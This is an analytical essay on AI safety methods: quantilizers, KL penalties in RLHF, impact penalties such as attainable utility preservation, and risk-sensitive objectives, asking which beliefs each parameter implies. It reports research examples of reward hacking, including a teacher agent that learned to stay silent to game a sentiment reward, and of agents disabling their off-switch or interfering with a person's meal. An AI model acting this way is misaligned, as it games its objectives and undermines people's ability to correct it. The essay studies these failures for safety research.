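In this problem the unknown state of the world is the cost function, so a prior is a probability distribution over cost functions. A designer who is certain that c* is the true cost believes the proxy is accurate up to 90 and that every point above 90 is worthless. The quantilizer is a Bayes rule under this prior.

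Quite different beliefs can lead to the same capped utility, because only the expected cost of each action matters to a Bayesian. Suppose the designer is sure that exactly one of the 1,000 equally likely actions is a disaster with a cost of 500. She thinks there is a 2% chance that it is the action scoring 100, a 1% chance that it is the one scoring 95, and no chance that it is an action scoring 90 or below. The expected costs are 10 for the top action and 5 for the one scoring 95, so both are worth 90 after subtracting them. A designer who expects many small exaggerations can have the same capped utility as this one, who expects a single catastrophe.

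But the capped utility doesn't require the agent to sample. Every action that scores at least 90 on the proxy is worth exactly 90 under this prior, so always taking the top action is a Bayes rule, and so is always taking the one that scores 93. If the designer thought the chance of a disaster at the top was 1.9% instead of 2%, the top action would be worth 90.5, and she should take it every time, accepting a 1.9% risk of losing 500 for half a point of expected utility.

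Decision theorists call an agent with a capped utility a satisficer, because it looks for an action that is good enough and doesn't care which one it finds. MIRI mentions the well-known objection that building a maximiser can be a very effective way to satisfice. A quantilizer can avoid this if handing the decision to a maximiser is very unlikely under γ. So an agent that had only the prior could build a maximiser, which is one of the things Taylor designed quantilizers to avoid.

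### What q can still reveal

An observer who sees an agent sampling from the top 10% of actions cannot work out its prior. The policy is optimal if the cap is at 90. It is also optimal if the cap is at 80, because every action in the top 10% is then worth 80. The maximiser is optimal in both cases too, and when there is no hidden cost.

The observer can still infer a lower bound. With a budget of 0.5, the 10% quantilizer is worth at least 90 under every permitted cost function. A 20% quantilizer is worth at most 90, its mean score, so the 10% quantilizer dominates it. The 10% quantilizer also dominates imitation, which is worth at most 50, and every other quantilizer with a larger q, but not those with a smaller q. For example, the 1% quantilizer is worth 99.5 if there is no hidden cost and 49.5 in the worst case. So if a designer sets q at 20% and is not making a dominated choice, she must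 be allowing for an average hidden cost of at least 2.

Admissibility therefore excludes many rules here, unlike in the problems where every rule is admissible. The budget is too small to make most of the high-scoring actions bad at once, so an agent benefits from spreading its choices over enough of them, even though any particular one could still be bad.

### Why a Bayesian never needs to randomise

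The quantilizer's prior does not explain its randomness, which is not unusual. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove that, for any fixed distribution over states, randomising does not reduce the lowest expected loss an agent can reach. The expected loss of a random choice is an average of the expected losses of the options it mixes, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

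Proposition 1 of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, is a sharper version. It states that, for a bounded utility function on a compact set of options, a random mixture is optimal exactly when every option in it is optimal. The companion post *Infrafunctions Proofs* gives the proof. If the mixture gave some probability to an inferior option, moving that probability to a better one would raise the expected utility, so the mixture would not be optimal.

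Diffractor worried about agents that can rewrite themselves. If an agent sometimes takes actions that its utility function ranks below others, it has an incentive to remove the randomness from its code. This seems to undermine any safety proposal that relies on sampling, including quantilizers. An agent with the belief c* has no such incentive, since all the actions it samples are tied. But it has no reason to keep the randomness either, and any small change in its beliefs would break the tie.

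Diffractor's post replaces the single utility function with a set of possible ones. The agent judges each distribution over actions by its worst expected utility across the set, a scoring rule Diffractor calls an infrafunction. For quantilizing, the set contains every function V whose average distance from U under γ is at most the budget. Diffractor credits this result to Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy, and describes the agent as believing that its utility function is "unfixably corrupted" but close to the truth on average under γ.

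For this agent, sampling is strictly better than any single action. With 1,000 equally likely actions and a budget of 0.5, the best guarantee from a single action is about −400, compared with 90 for the 10% quantilizer. But a set of possibilities is not a prior, because its members have no probabilities attached. The agent samples because it prepares for the worst member of the set, which is a rule for acting under uncertainty, not a further belief about the proxy.

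Sampling helps only because the cost function cannot change in response to the draw. Grünwald and Dawid make this assumption in their games, where Nature takes no account of the action chosen. If the adversary could see which action the agent had drawn, it would put the full 500 on that action every time. The assumption is usually reasonable for an error in a proxy, since whether a pinball trick counts as cheating does not depend on how the agent chose it. It would be less reasonable if another party could observe the agent's choice and exploit it.

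In some problems, the least favourable prior does determine what the agent should do. In Grünwald and Dawid's opening example, an agent announces a probability distribution over outcomes, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. The only optimal announcement is the agent's actual belief, whatever that is, so there is a single best act under the least favourable prior. In the quantilizer's game, the payoff is linear in the agent's probabilities, so the least favourable prior leaves more than one act tied for best.

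A commenter on Diffractor's post was uneasy about a method that requires randomness and about reasoning from the worst case. They asked whether an agent could instead have a probability distribution over utility functions and consider the worst 10% of possibilities. That agent would have a genuine prior, but its caution would also depend on the 10% cutoff, which someone would still have to choose.

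### Between quantilizing and maximising

The budget k limits the average cost under γ, which allows a rare action to have an enormous cost. Diffractor's main new result shows what happens when the designer limits something other than the average. For an exponent r of 1 or more, suppose the costs must satisfy

(E_γ[c^r])^(1/r) ≤ k.

This quantity is called the L^r norm of the cost. At r = 1 it is the average. At r = 2 it is the root mean square, which gives more weight to large costs. As r goes to infinity it becomes the largest cost of any action that γ can produce. The best policy is then

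π(a) ∝ γ(a)·max(U(a) − t, 0)^(r−1)

for some cutoff t. As r approaches 1, the weight becomes equal for all actions above the cutoff, and the policy is a quantilizer. At r = 2, an action that beats the cutoff by 6 points gets three times as much extra weight as one that beats it by 2. As r goes to infinity, all the weight goes to the best action. The proof of this formula in *Infrafunctions Proofs* is only at "a physics level of rigor", in Diffractor's words. The argument is that at the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth the same on every action the agent uses, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some.

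With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a designer can choose the budget in each case so that the cutoff is 90:

| What the budget limits | Budget | Best policy | Mean proxy score | Worst expected cost | Largest possible cost of a one-in-a-thousand action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (r = 1) | 0.5 | Sample evenly from the top 10% | 95 | 5 | 500 |
| Root mean square cost (r = 2) | 1.83 | Sample in proportion to the excess over 90 | 96.7 | 6.7 | 58 |
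| Largest cost (r = ∞) | 10 | Take the best action | 100 | 10 | 10 |

All three policies guarantee 90, and in all three games max(U − 90, 0) is a best choice for the adversary. A quantilizer, a maximiser and a policy in between are therefore all optimal for the same capped utility. The designer's choice among them depends on how concentrated she thinks the hidden cost could be. If no action can have a hidden cost above 10, she has no reason to spread her choices, but if one action might have a hidden cost of 500, she has a strong reason to. This belief about the proxy is important, but it doesn't appear in the prior that makes each policy optimal.

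Diffractor could not say what kind of uncertainty about a utility function would lead an agent to use a softmax, the exponential weighting that a KL penalty produces.

### What the budget measures

In Kosoy's version of the game, the natural value for the budget k is the average of max(U − U*, 0) under the base distribution γ, where U* is the true utility. This average measures how much the proxy overstates utility, and understatements don't offset it. If the proxy overstates a tenth of the base actions by 5 points and understates the rest by 20, then k is 0.5, although the proxy is too low on average.

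With k set this way, the value of the game is a lower bound on the quantilizer's expected true utility, because the true overstatement is one of the costs the adversary could have chosen. Any understatement can only raise the true utility. In the running example, a designer who is right that the average overstatement is 0.5 can count on an expected true utility of at least 90 from the 10% quantilizer, even though she doesn't know which actions the proxy scores wrongly.

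This makes k the best candidate for a hidden belief in a quantilizer. A value for k is a claim about the world that can be true or false, and two designers can disagree about it. But the claim concerns only one average, so many priors are compatible with it. To set q from k, the designer also needs the spread of proxy scores and a decision to guard against the worst case. If the scores ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, the same budget of 0.5 would call for a q of about 3% instead of 10%.

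### When imitating or maximising is better

Kosoy's budget counts only overstatements, so nothing can offset them. Carey instead writes the true performance as U + I, where I is an implicit reward that the proxy leaves out, and requires only that I average at least −k under the human demonstrations. He reasons that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must demonstrate it. If I can never be positive, this is the same as Taylor's setting and a quantilizer has the best guarantee, but otherwise hidden benefits on some actions can offset hidden harms on others.

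Carey proves that if an action can have a hidden benefit of up to b, the q-quantilizer's guarantee is its mean proxy score minus k/q minus (1/q − 1)·b. In the running example with k = 0.5, a b of 1 point lowers the 10% quantilizer's guarantee from 90 to 81. The adversary gives a benefit of 1 to every action outside the top 10%, which raises the average under γ by 0.9, and then adds enough harm inside the top 10% to lower the average by the same amount.

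The agent can respond by being more cautious, which means choosing a larger q. Allowing benefits of up to b has the same effect on the best q as raising the budget from k to k + b. With b = 1, the best q rises to about 17% and the guarantee recovers to about 83.7. Once b reaches 49.5, the agent should imitate.

If benefits and harms can both be of any size, imitating γ is the only policy with any guarantee. A policy that differs from γ must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. The adversary can put a huge harm on the first and a huge benefit on the second, in proportions that leave the average under γ unchanged, so the agent's expected loss has no limit. A policy that copies γ exactly avoids this because its expected implicit reward is the average that the assumption restricts.

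Maximising can be the best response when harms have a limit but benefits do not. Suppose no action has a hidden harm of more than 10. Taking the top action then guarantees 90, while imitation guarantees only 49.5. If the limit on harm is 60, the maximiser's guarantee falls to 40 and imitation is better. The 10% quantilizer then does worse than both, with a guarantee of 35, because benefits on other actions can offset a harm of 60 on every action it might choose.

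Carey's theorem about this case is too strong as printed. It puts every strategy's guarantee below both the maximiser's and the imitator's, which cannot hold when those two differ, because the larger exceeds the smaller. The proof shows only that a strategy's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the two, so no strategy can beat the larger one. This is enough for Carey's conclusion that an agent in this situation should either maximise or imitate.

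The right policy therefore depends heavily on which errors the designer considers possible. Even if the average error on the demonstrations is the same, the best policy can be to imitate, to quantilize or to maximise. A designer who picks a quantilizer for its guarantee implicitly assumes that the proxy misses harms but few benefits.

Carey doubts that this assumption holds for very general tasks. He argues in *When to use quantilization* that a fully autonomous system's actions could have astronomically good or bad effects, so in theory imitation is the only safe choice. MIRI reports a related limitation from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers behave poorly if the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer might keep most of the hidden harm of such actions and lose the hidden benefit that balanced it.

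Carey considers the question open for narrower tasks and lists the conditions that would have to hold. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be good enough, and people must have captured everything important in either the proxy or the demonstrations. The system must not make large unseen benefits rarer. The proxy must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to make departing from imitation worthwhile.

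Carey's experimental results did not match the theory closely. Of his three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower how much the designer values a game. Yet the quantilizers did best on the hopping robot, where the implicit reward has no upper limit and the guarantee doesn't apply. He notes that the trained agents only approximated quantilizers, and that they learned from a sample of human play instead of the full base distribution. The theorems concern the worst possible cost function, whereas each of his tasks had one particular cost function that nobody had chosen to be adversarial, so the result doesn't contradict them. But it suggests that a designer who wants good average performance can't choose between quantilizing and imitating from the guarantees alone.

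## What beliefs stand behind KL penalties and impact penalties?

A KL penalty lowers an agent's reward for departing from a reference policy π₀. Developers use it mainly to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and the penalty is supposed to stop the language model from exploiting them, so one would expect the penalty's strength τ to reflect how bad the developers think those mistakes are.

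### The adversary behind a KL penalty

If r(a) is the proxy reward for action a, the best policy for a given τ is

π*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a)·exp(r(a)/τ).

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = τ log Z + τ log(π*(a)/π₀(a)). Putting this into the agent's objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π₀) = τ log Z − τ·KL(π‖π*).

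The last term is zero if π = π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Its value after the penalty is τ log Z.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that for a wide class of penalties, the best policy under the penalty is also optimal for a different reward function with no penalty. An imagined adversary picks this other reward function to hurt the agent, and is penalized for moving it away from the original.

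Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out what the adversary can do when the penalty is a KL divergence. It can subtract an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action, provided that Σ π₀(a)·exp(Δr(a)/τ) ≤ 1. The subtraction that hurts a policy π most is Δr(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which is largest for the actions that π makes much more likely than π₀ does. This lowers the agent's expected reward by τ·KL(π‖π₀), which is the penalty. The result answers Diffractor's open question about softmax policies, because an agent that guards against this set of errors will weight its actions exponentially.

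The adversary facing π* subtracts r(a) − τ log Z from the reward r(a) of each action, which leaves every action worth τ log Z. The numbers below are for three actions and τ = 1.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reference policy × exp(reward) | 0.50 | 1.09 | 2.01 |
| Best policy | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Adversary's change to the reward | +1.28 | +0.28 | −1.72 |
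| Adjusted reward | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The third row adds up to Z, which is about 3.60, and its logarithm is 1.28.

So the policy in the table is optimal only for someone who believes all three actions are equally good, and that person would have no reason to prefer it to always taking A, or to any other policy. The belief behind a KL penalty therefore doesn't rule out any actions, whereas the capped utility behind a quantilizer at least rules out those below the cap.

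It is also an odd belief for a cautious developer. The adversary can lower one reward only if it raises others, so ordinary behaviour scores higher under the adjusted rewards than under the proxy. Imitating π₀ earns 0.7 under the proxy and 1.28 after the adjustment. A developer who worries that her reward model is too generous probably doesn't believe that it undervalues ordinary behaviour.

As with the quantilizer, the policy's guarantee against the whole set of permitted errors singles it out. The best policy is worth at least 1.28 whatever the adversary does. If the agent always takes C, the adversary can subtract log 10, or about 2.3, which leaves 0.70. Imitation also guarantees only 0.70.

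### A prior over outputs

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explains the same formula without an adversary. It treats the reference policy as a prior and multiplies it by a likelihood of exp(r/τ), and the best policy is the posterior. We can picture the likelihood as the chance that a judge approves an action. The judge always approves the highest-scoring action, and the chance falls by a factor of e for each τ points another action scores below it. In the example, the judge approves A 5% of the time, B 14% of the time and C always. An observer who learns that the judge approved the action, but not which action it was, should update the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.14, 0.30, 0.56).

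This prior isn't a belief about what people value or whether the reward model is right, and the paper's argument for the penalty would hold even if the reward were perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the single highest-scoring text, but people want a language model that can write more than one. On this reading, τ sets how much evidence a point of reward provides, though the paper concedes that the Bayesian view has so far been of limited help in choosing such settings.

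A developer who sets τ = 1 in the example can therefore describe her hidden prior as a belief that A, B and C are worth 1.28 each, or as a 50–40–10 split over what the model will write. These descriptions answer different questions and can lead to opposite advice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a developer represents her uncertainty as a distribution over rewards, the inference reading makes an uncertain output more attractive and the adversarial reading makes it less attractive. The paper adds that the strength of the KL penalty and the strength of the pessimism about rewards serve different purposes and need not be equal.

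### How fast large errors must become rare

The limit on the adversary is more informative than the belief that comes out of the game. Under that limit, the share of π₀'s outputs that the proxy overrates by x points or more is at most exp(−x/τ). At τ = 1, no more than about one output in 22,000 can be overrated by 10 points or more, and an output that π₀ produces once in a thousand times can be overrated by at most 6.9 points. The quantilizer's adversary, with a budget of 0.5, could put a cost of 500 on an action that rare. A developer who relies on the KL penalty for its guarantee is assuming that large errors become exponentially rare at a rate set by τ. Like the quantilizer's cost budget, this assumption about the world can be false.

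In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when it is false. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from π₀.

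Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The table shows two ways an agent can gain 10 points of average proxy reward by occasionally producing an output with a huge error.

| Size of the error | Chance under π₀ | How often the agent uses it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% of the time | 10 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
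| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% of the time | 10 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can get the same gain with less KL by exploiting larger errors. If the outputs with these errors are no more useful than ordinary ones, the true utility doesn't improve. With an exponential tail, an error of 1,000 would have a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Using it 1% of the time would result in a KL of almost 10, which is about as much as the agent gains at τ = 1.

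The formula for the best policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z is then infinite for every τ. There is no best policy and no finite value τ log Z for the actions to share, so the KL penalty no longer corresponds to a hidden belief in the cases where it also fails to protect anyone.

Light-tailed error is not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true utility is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, then true utility grows without limit as τ goes to zero. But they describe another case where the error averages zero at every level of true utility and only outputs of middling quality have any error. Selecting for the highest proxy scores then favors middling outputs with large positive errors, and average true utility goes to zero, its starting value.

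Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal, which means light tails. Scores for random tokens were more ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would produce a KL of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. The assumption behind τ therefore seems reasonable for this model, although nobody can search all possible texts. Earlier experiments had still found that true performance falls when training optimizes a proxy too far, and Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and utility are not independent.

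Several later papers respond by changing what the developer assumes about errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. In the table it rises as the error becomes more extreme. The paper proves that for a large family of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this kind of divergence also limits how far a policy can inflate its reward. As the order approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL, and as the order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer restricts. By choosing the order, a developer expresses a belief about how common very large errors are, which she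 cannot do with τ alone.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) instead uses a reward that cannot have large errors. It rewards a response by the estimated probability that people prefer it to a reference response, which is always between 0 and 1, and attributes the stability of training to this bound. Kwa and colleagues also recommend bounded rewards, but they warn that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

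*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that an agent kept close to π₀ while it maximises a flawed reward is still maximising a flawed reward. It proposes correcting the reward itself instead, and notes that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty at all. One of those runs scores answers with rules instead of a reward model, so there may be less error to guard against. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the KL penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model but made results worse with one that erred on the low side. This makes sense if both devices guard against the same mistakes, because a developer who uses both is then counting the same belief twice.

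### When the reference policy is a guess

The assumption about errors concerns π₀'s outputs, so it matters where π₀ comes from. For language models, π₀ is usually a model that learned to predict human text, so the developer has only an imitation of the people they trust.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to an imitation of people without staying close to the people themselves. Suppose a human demonstrator never takes some action, but the imitator cannot rule this action out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that matches the imitator exactly, and so takes the action one time in a thousand, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the demonstrator.

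Their main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours those with short programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, another makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising the proxy reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the switching version about a millionth of the weight of the original. The agent can then wait for the event and start maximising the proxy reward, which adds a total of about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), however long it continues. More training data doesn't reduce this total for a given event. It only makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, and does so extremely slowly.

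Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the Mixtral 8x7B base model wrote the student's side and served as π₀. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They could not make a fixed penalty work, because a weak one had no effect once the agent found a good enough strategy and a strong one stopped the agent from learning anything. They gave the agent a total KL budget for each conversation instead.

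With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget early on to start this pattern, and staying silent afterward used almost none. With 10 nats, it learned the same behavior less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

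A budget of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that π₀ does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, a bad behaviour that is very rare among people is much more common under the imitator, so a τ that would suit people is too small for the imitator.

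This is also a problem for the inference reading. A good prior over outputs should leave open whatever the data cannot rule out, and the agent exploits this openness. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses. If the true demonstrator is among these hypotheses, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, so they do not form a prior, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so no one has tested the proposal experimentally.

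### An impact weight as a probability

The weight λ of an impact penalty is easier to derive from a belief. Suppose a designer thinks that the stated reward R is what matters with probability 1 − ε, and that some unknown other goal matters instead with probability ε. Let D(a) be how much action a reduces what the agent could later achieve for that other goal, in the same units as R. Leaving out a constant, the expected value of the action is

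(1 − ε)·R(a) − ε·D(a).

Dividing by 1 − ε gives R(a) − λ·D(a), where λ = ε/(1 − ε), and does not change the ranking of actions. The impact weight λ is therefore the odds that something else matters. If ε is 1/11, λ is 0.1.

A robot can gain 1 point by taking a shortcut, but it would break a vase and lose 12 points on the other goal. At λ = 0.1, the shortcut is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the robot goes the long way round. If a designer sets ε to 1/21, then λ = 0.05 and the shortcut is worth 0.4, so her robot takes it. The penalty on the pinball trick corresponded to a probability only up to 12, but here every λ corresponds to a probability. For example, λ = 3 corresponds to 75%.

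Besides the probability, the designer needs a view about which other goals might matter and how much. If she is certain that the stated task matters, a λ of 0.1 could mean that another task is certain to follow but is only a tenth as important, or that an equally important task has a 10% chance of following.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, build an agent around a belief of this kind. They assume that after the current task, people will want the agent to do another one in the same environment. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state, and they give all the tasks the same probability, which they openly call a prior. A task that would take n steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor just below 1, and an impossible task is worth 0. The agent receives its normal reward plus β times the average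 worth of the future tasks. If it breaks a vase, it loses the value of every task that needs the vase.

An agent that takes this belief literally will interfere with other people. In one test, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. The agent takes the dish off the belt because future tasks that involve the dish would be impossible once it was eaten. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the extra reward as depending on the agent's own ability to complete tasks, not on the diner's plans.

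Krakovna and colleagues fix this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic environment, the agent now values keeping each future task achievable only up to the level that doing nothing would have preserved. A Bayesian could have this utility if she saw no value in saving an option that would otherwise have disappeared. Krakovna and colleagues give a different reason for the baseline, which is that an agent that does nothing has not caused the bad outcomes that follow, so these are not side effects of its actions. This is a judgement about responsibility, which a designer could make whatever probabilities she gave to future tasks.

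They tested the method in small grid worlds. An agent with no extra reward caused one side effect per episode in a room with a vase, one in a room with a box it could push into a corner, and two in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state avoided only the vase side effect. The tasks in the other two rooms required irreversible steps, so this agent lost its extra reward whether or not it avoided side effects. The future-task agent caused no side effects in any of the three rooms. Adding the baseline also stopped it from interfering with the sushi, which it had always done otherwise. A neural-network approximation could handle a larger puzzle but was less reliable, causing about one side effect per episode there.

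The paper describes β as the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, but the experimenters chose it by trying values from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeping the highest one that still let the agent complete its task. If the current and future tasks were rival accounts of what matters, a β of 1,000 would correspond to a 99.9% chance that the current task is irrelevant, but someone could choose that value without believing this. Under the experimenters' method, the value depends mostly on how easily the agent can do its task without side effects.

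### Can a belief object to gains?

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, generated at random in the paper's experiments. For each function, the agent estimates how much reward it could obtain after taking an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute differences between these estimates, divided by the total reward it could obtain after doing nothing.

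Turner and colleagues say that, loosely, λ expresses "the designer's beliefs about the extent to which R might be misspecified". By the odds formula, their default of 0.67 would mean a 40% chance that something else matters. But they prove that if a designer multiplies R by 10, she must also multiply λ by 10 to get the same behaviour, though her beliefs about misspecification have presumably not changed. So λ can express a probability only after she has fixed how the points of R compare with the points of the penalty. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which reduces all the auxiliary values to zero and incurs a penalty of λ. The agent therefore never finishes if λ is above 1, which by the odds formula would mean that the stated reward is more likely wrong than right.

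They penalise gains because of what happens when people try to correct the agent. Suppose the agent would be shut down if it did nothing. Disabling the off-switch then greatly increases what it can achieve for nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The results of their tests support the argument:

| Agent | Leaves the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Rescues a vase without putting it back in danger | Lets a pallet reach a person |
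|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, gains and losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability, an earlier penalty, counts only losses in the agent's ability to reach other states. AUP prevented side effects with as few as five random auxiliary rewards, so it did not need an accurate list of goals. However, a version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead, and a shutdown two steps away hardly affected the comparison.

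The belief behind λ = ε/(1 − ε) can't explain a penalty on gains. Suppose an agent can finish its task equally well in two ways, and the first leaves it better able to pursue every other goal. If the designer is unsure only about which goal matters, the first is better whatever probabilities she assigns. An agent using AUP prefers the second, which is dominated in this model.

Turner and colleagues reasonably reply that an agent's abilities are useful to people only if they can still redirect the agent. But then the penalty on gains depends on a different belief from the penalty on losses. The penalty on gains depends on how likely it is that a gain in ability comes from escaping correction, and how much harm that would do. The penalty on losses depends on the chance that the reward is wrong. There is no reason to weight the two penalties equally, but AUP gives them a single λ.

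A designer could also try to justify both penalties by saying that she doesn't know whether people want each auxiliary goal or its opposite. If x is the change in what the agent can achieve for one auxiliary goal, then R − λ|x| is the lowest value of R + wx over all weights w between −λ and λ. An agent using AUP therefore optimizes for the worst case, in which people dislike whatever change it makes.

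This worst case need not correspond to any prior. In an example that omits AUP's scaling division, λ is 0.5 and two actions each earn 3 points. One raises the attainable value of an auxiliary goal by 10, and the other lowers it by 10. Both score 3 − 5 = −2, so the agent does nothing, which scores 0. But for any fixed w, a coin toss between the two actions is worth exactly 3 on average, so at least one of them is worth 3 or more. Therefore, no belief about w makes doing nothing the best choice. The agent is in the same position as the one that took a steady 2 when a coin toss offered 5.5.

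She can still defend the penalty by supposing that people simply want the agent's abilities to stay as they are. In that case λ measures how much they mind a change, and she would keep the penalty even if she were certain about everything else.

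## Can a dial's belief be told apart from its risk attitude?

An agent with the pessimism parameter θ values an option at −θ log E[exp(−r/θ)], where r is the option's uncertain reward. As with the earlier bet on 0 or 10 at even odds, we can explain the agent's caution as distrust of its beliefs or as dislike of spread in the reward. To infer a belief from θ, we need some way to choose between these explanations.

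### One formula, two readings

On the risk reading, the agent's beliefs stay fixed and its utility for a reward r is −exp(−r/θ). This curve flattens as r rises, so losing a point lowers utility more than gaining one raises it. At θ = 5, the bet's two outcomes have utilities of −1 and −0.135, which average −0.568. A sure reward of 2.83 has the same utility, and economists call this amount the bet's certainty equivalent. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the formula this way, with β in place of 1/θ.

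On the other reading, the adversary replaces the belief b₀ with b at a price of θ·KL(b‖b₀). Let Z = E[exp(−r/θ)] under b₀, and let b*(s) = b₀(s)·exp(−r(s)/θ)/Z for each state s. The algebra that worked for the KL penalty, with the signs reversed, gives

E_b[r] + θ·KL(b‖b₀) = −θ log Z + θ·KL(b‖b*).

The last term is zero only when b = b*, so the adversary chooses b*, and the option is worth −θ log Z. Someone who really believed the adversary's 88% chance of the bad outcome would value the bet at only 1.19. The value under −θ log Z is 1.64 higher because it includes the adversary's penalty.

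If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2θ). The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/θ and incurs a penalty of half that amount. Suppose option A has mean 10 and variance 4, and option B has mean 9 and variance 0.5.

| θ | Value of A | Value of B | Adversary's mean for A | Adversary's mean for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 2 | 8 | B |
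| 1 | 8 | 8.75 | 6 | 8.5 | B |
| 1.75 | 8.86 | 8.86 | 7.71 | 8.71 | Tie |
| 2.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 | A |
| 5 | 9.6 | 8.95 | 9.2 | 8.9 | A |

The choice flips at θ = 1.75, where A's extra point of mean exactly offsets its extra variance. At θ = 2.5 the agent takes A even though the adversary's means favour B. So even on the adversarial reading, the agent doesn't simply act on the adversary's pessimistic beliefs. The adversary also distorts each option's prospects separately to score that option, whereas a prior would have to be a single belief that covers both options.

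The value depends on σ² and θ only through their ratio, so a designer who doubles both variances and sets θ = 2 gets the same choices as one who keeps the original variances and sets θ = 1. The first designer's agent believes the world is more uncertain but minds the uncertainty less, and nobody could distinguish the two agents by their choices between such options.

### What bets on two urns can reveal

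Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the adversarial formula in 2001 for people who don't fully trust their own model of the world. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) worked out what an observer could learn from such a person's choices. If every option's payoff depends only on states with no given probabilities, the observer can't separate the readings, because the person ranks those options exactly as an expected utility maximiser with a more curved utility would. To separate them, the observer needs a second source of uncertainty that the person treats differently.

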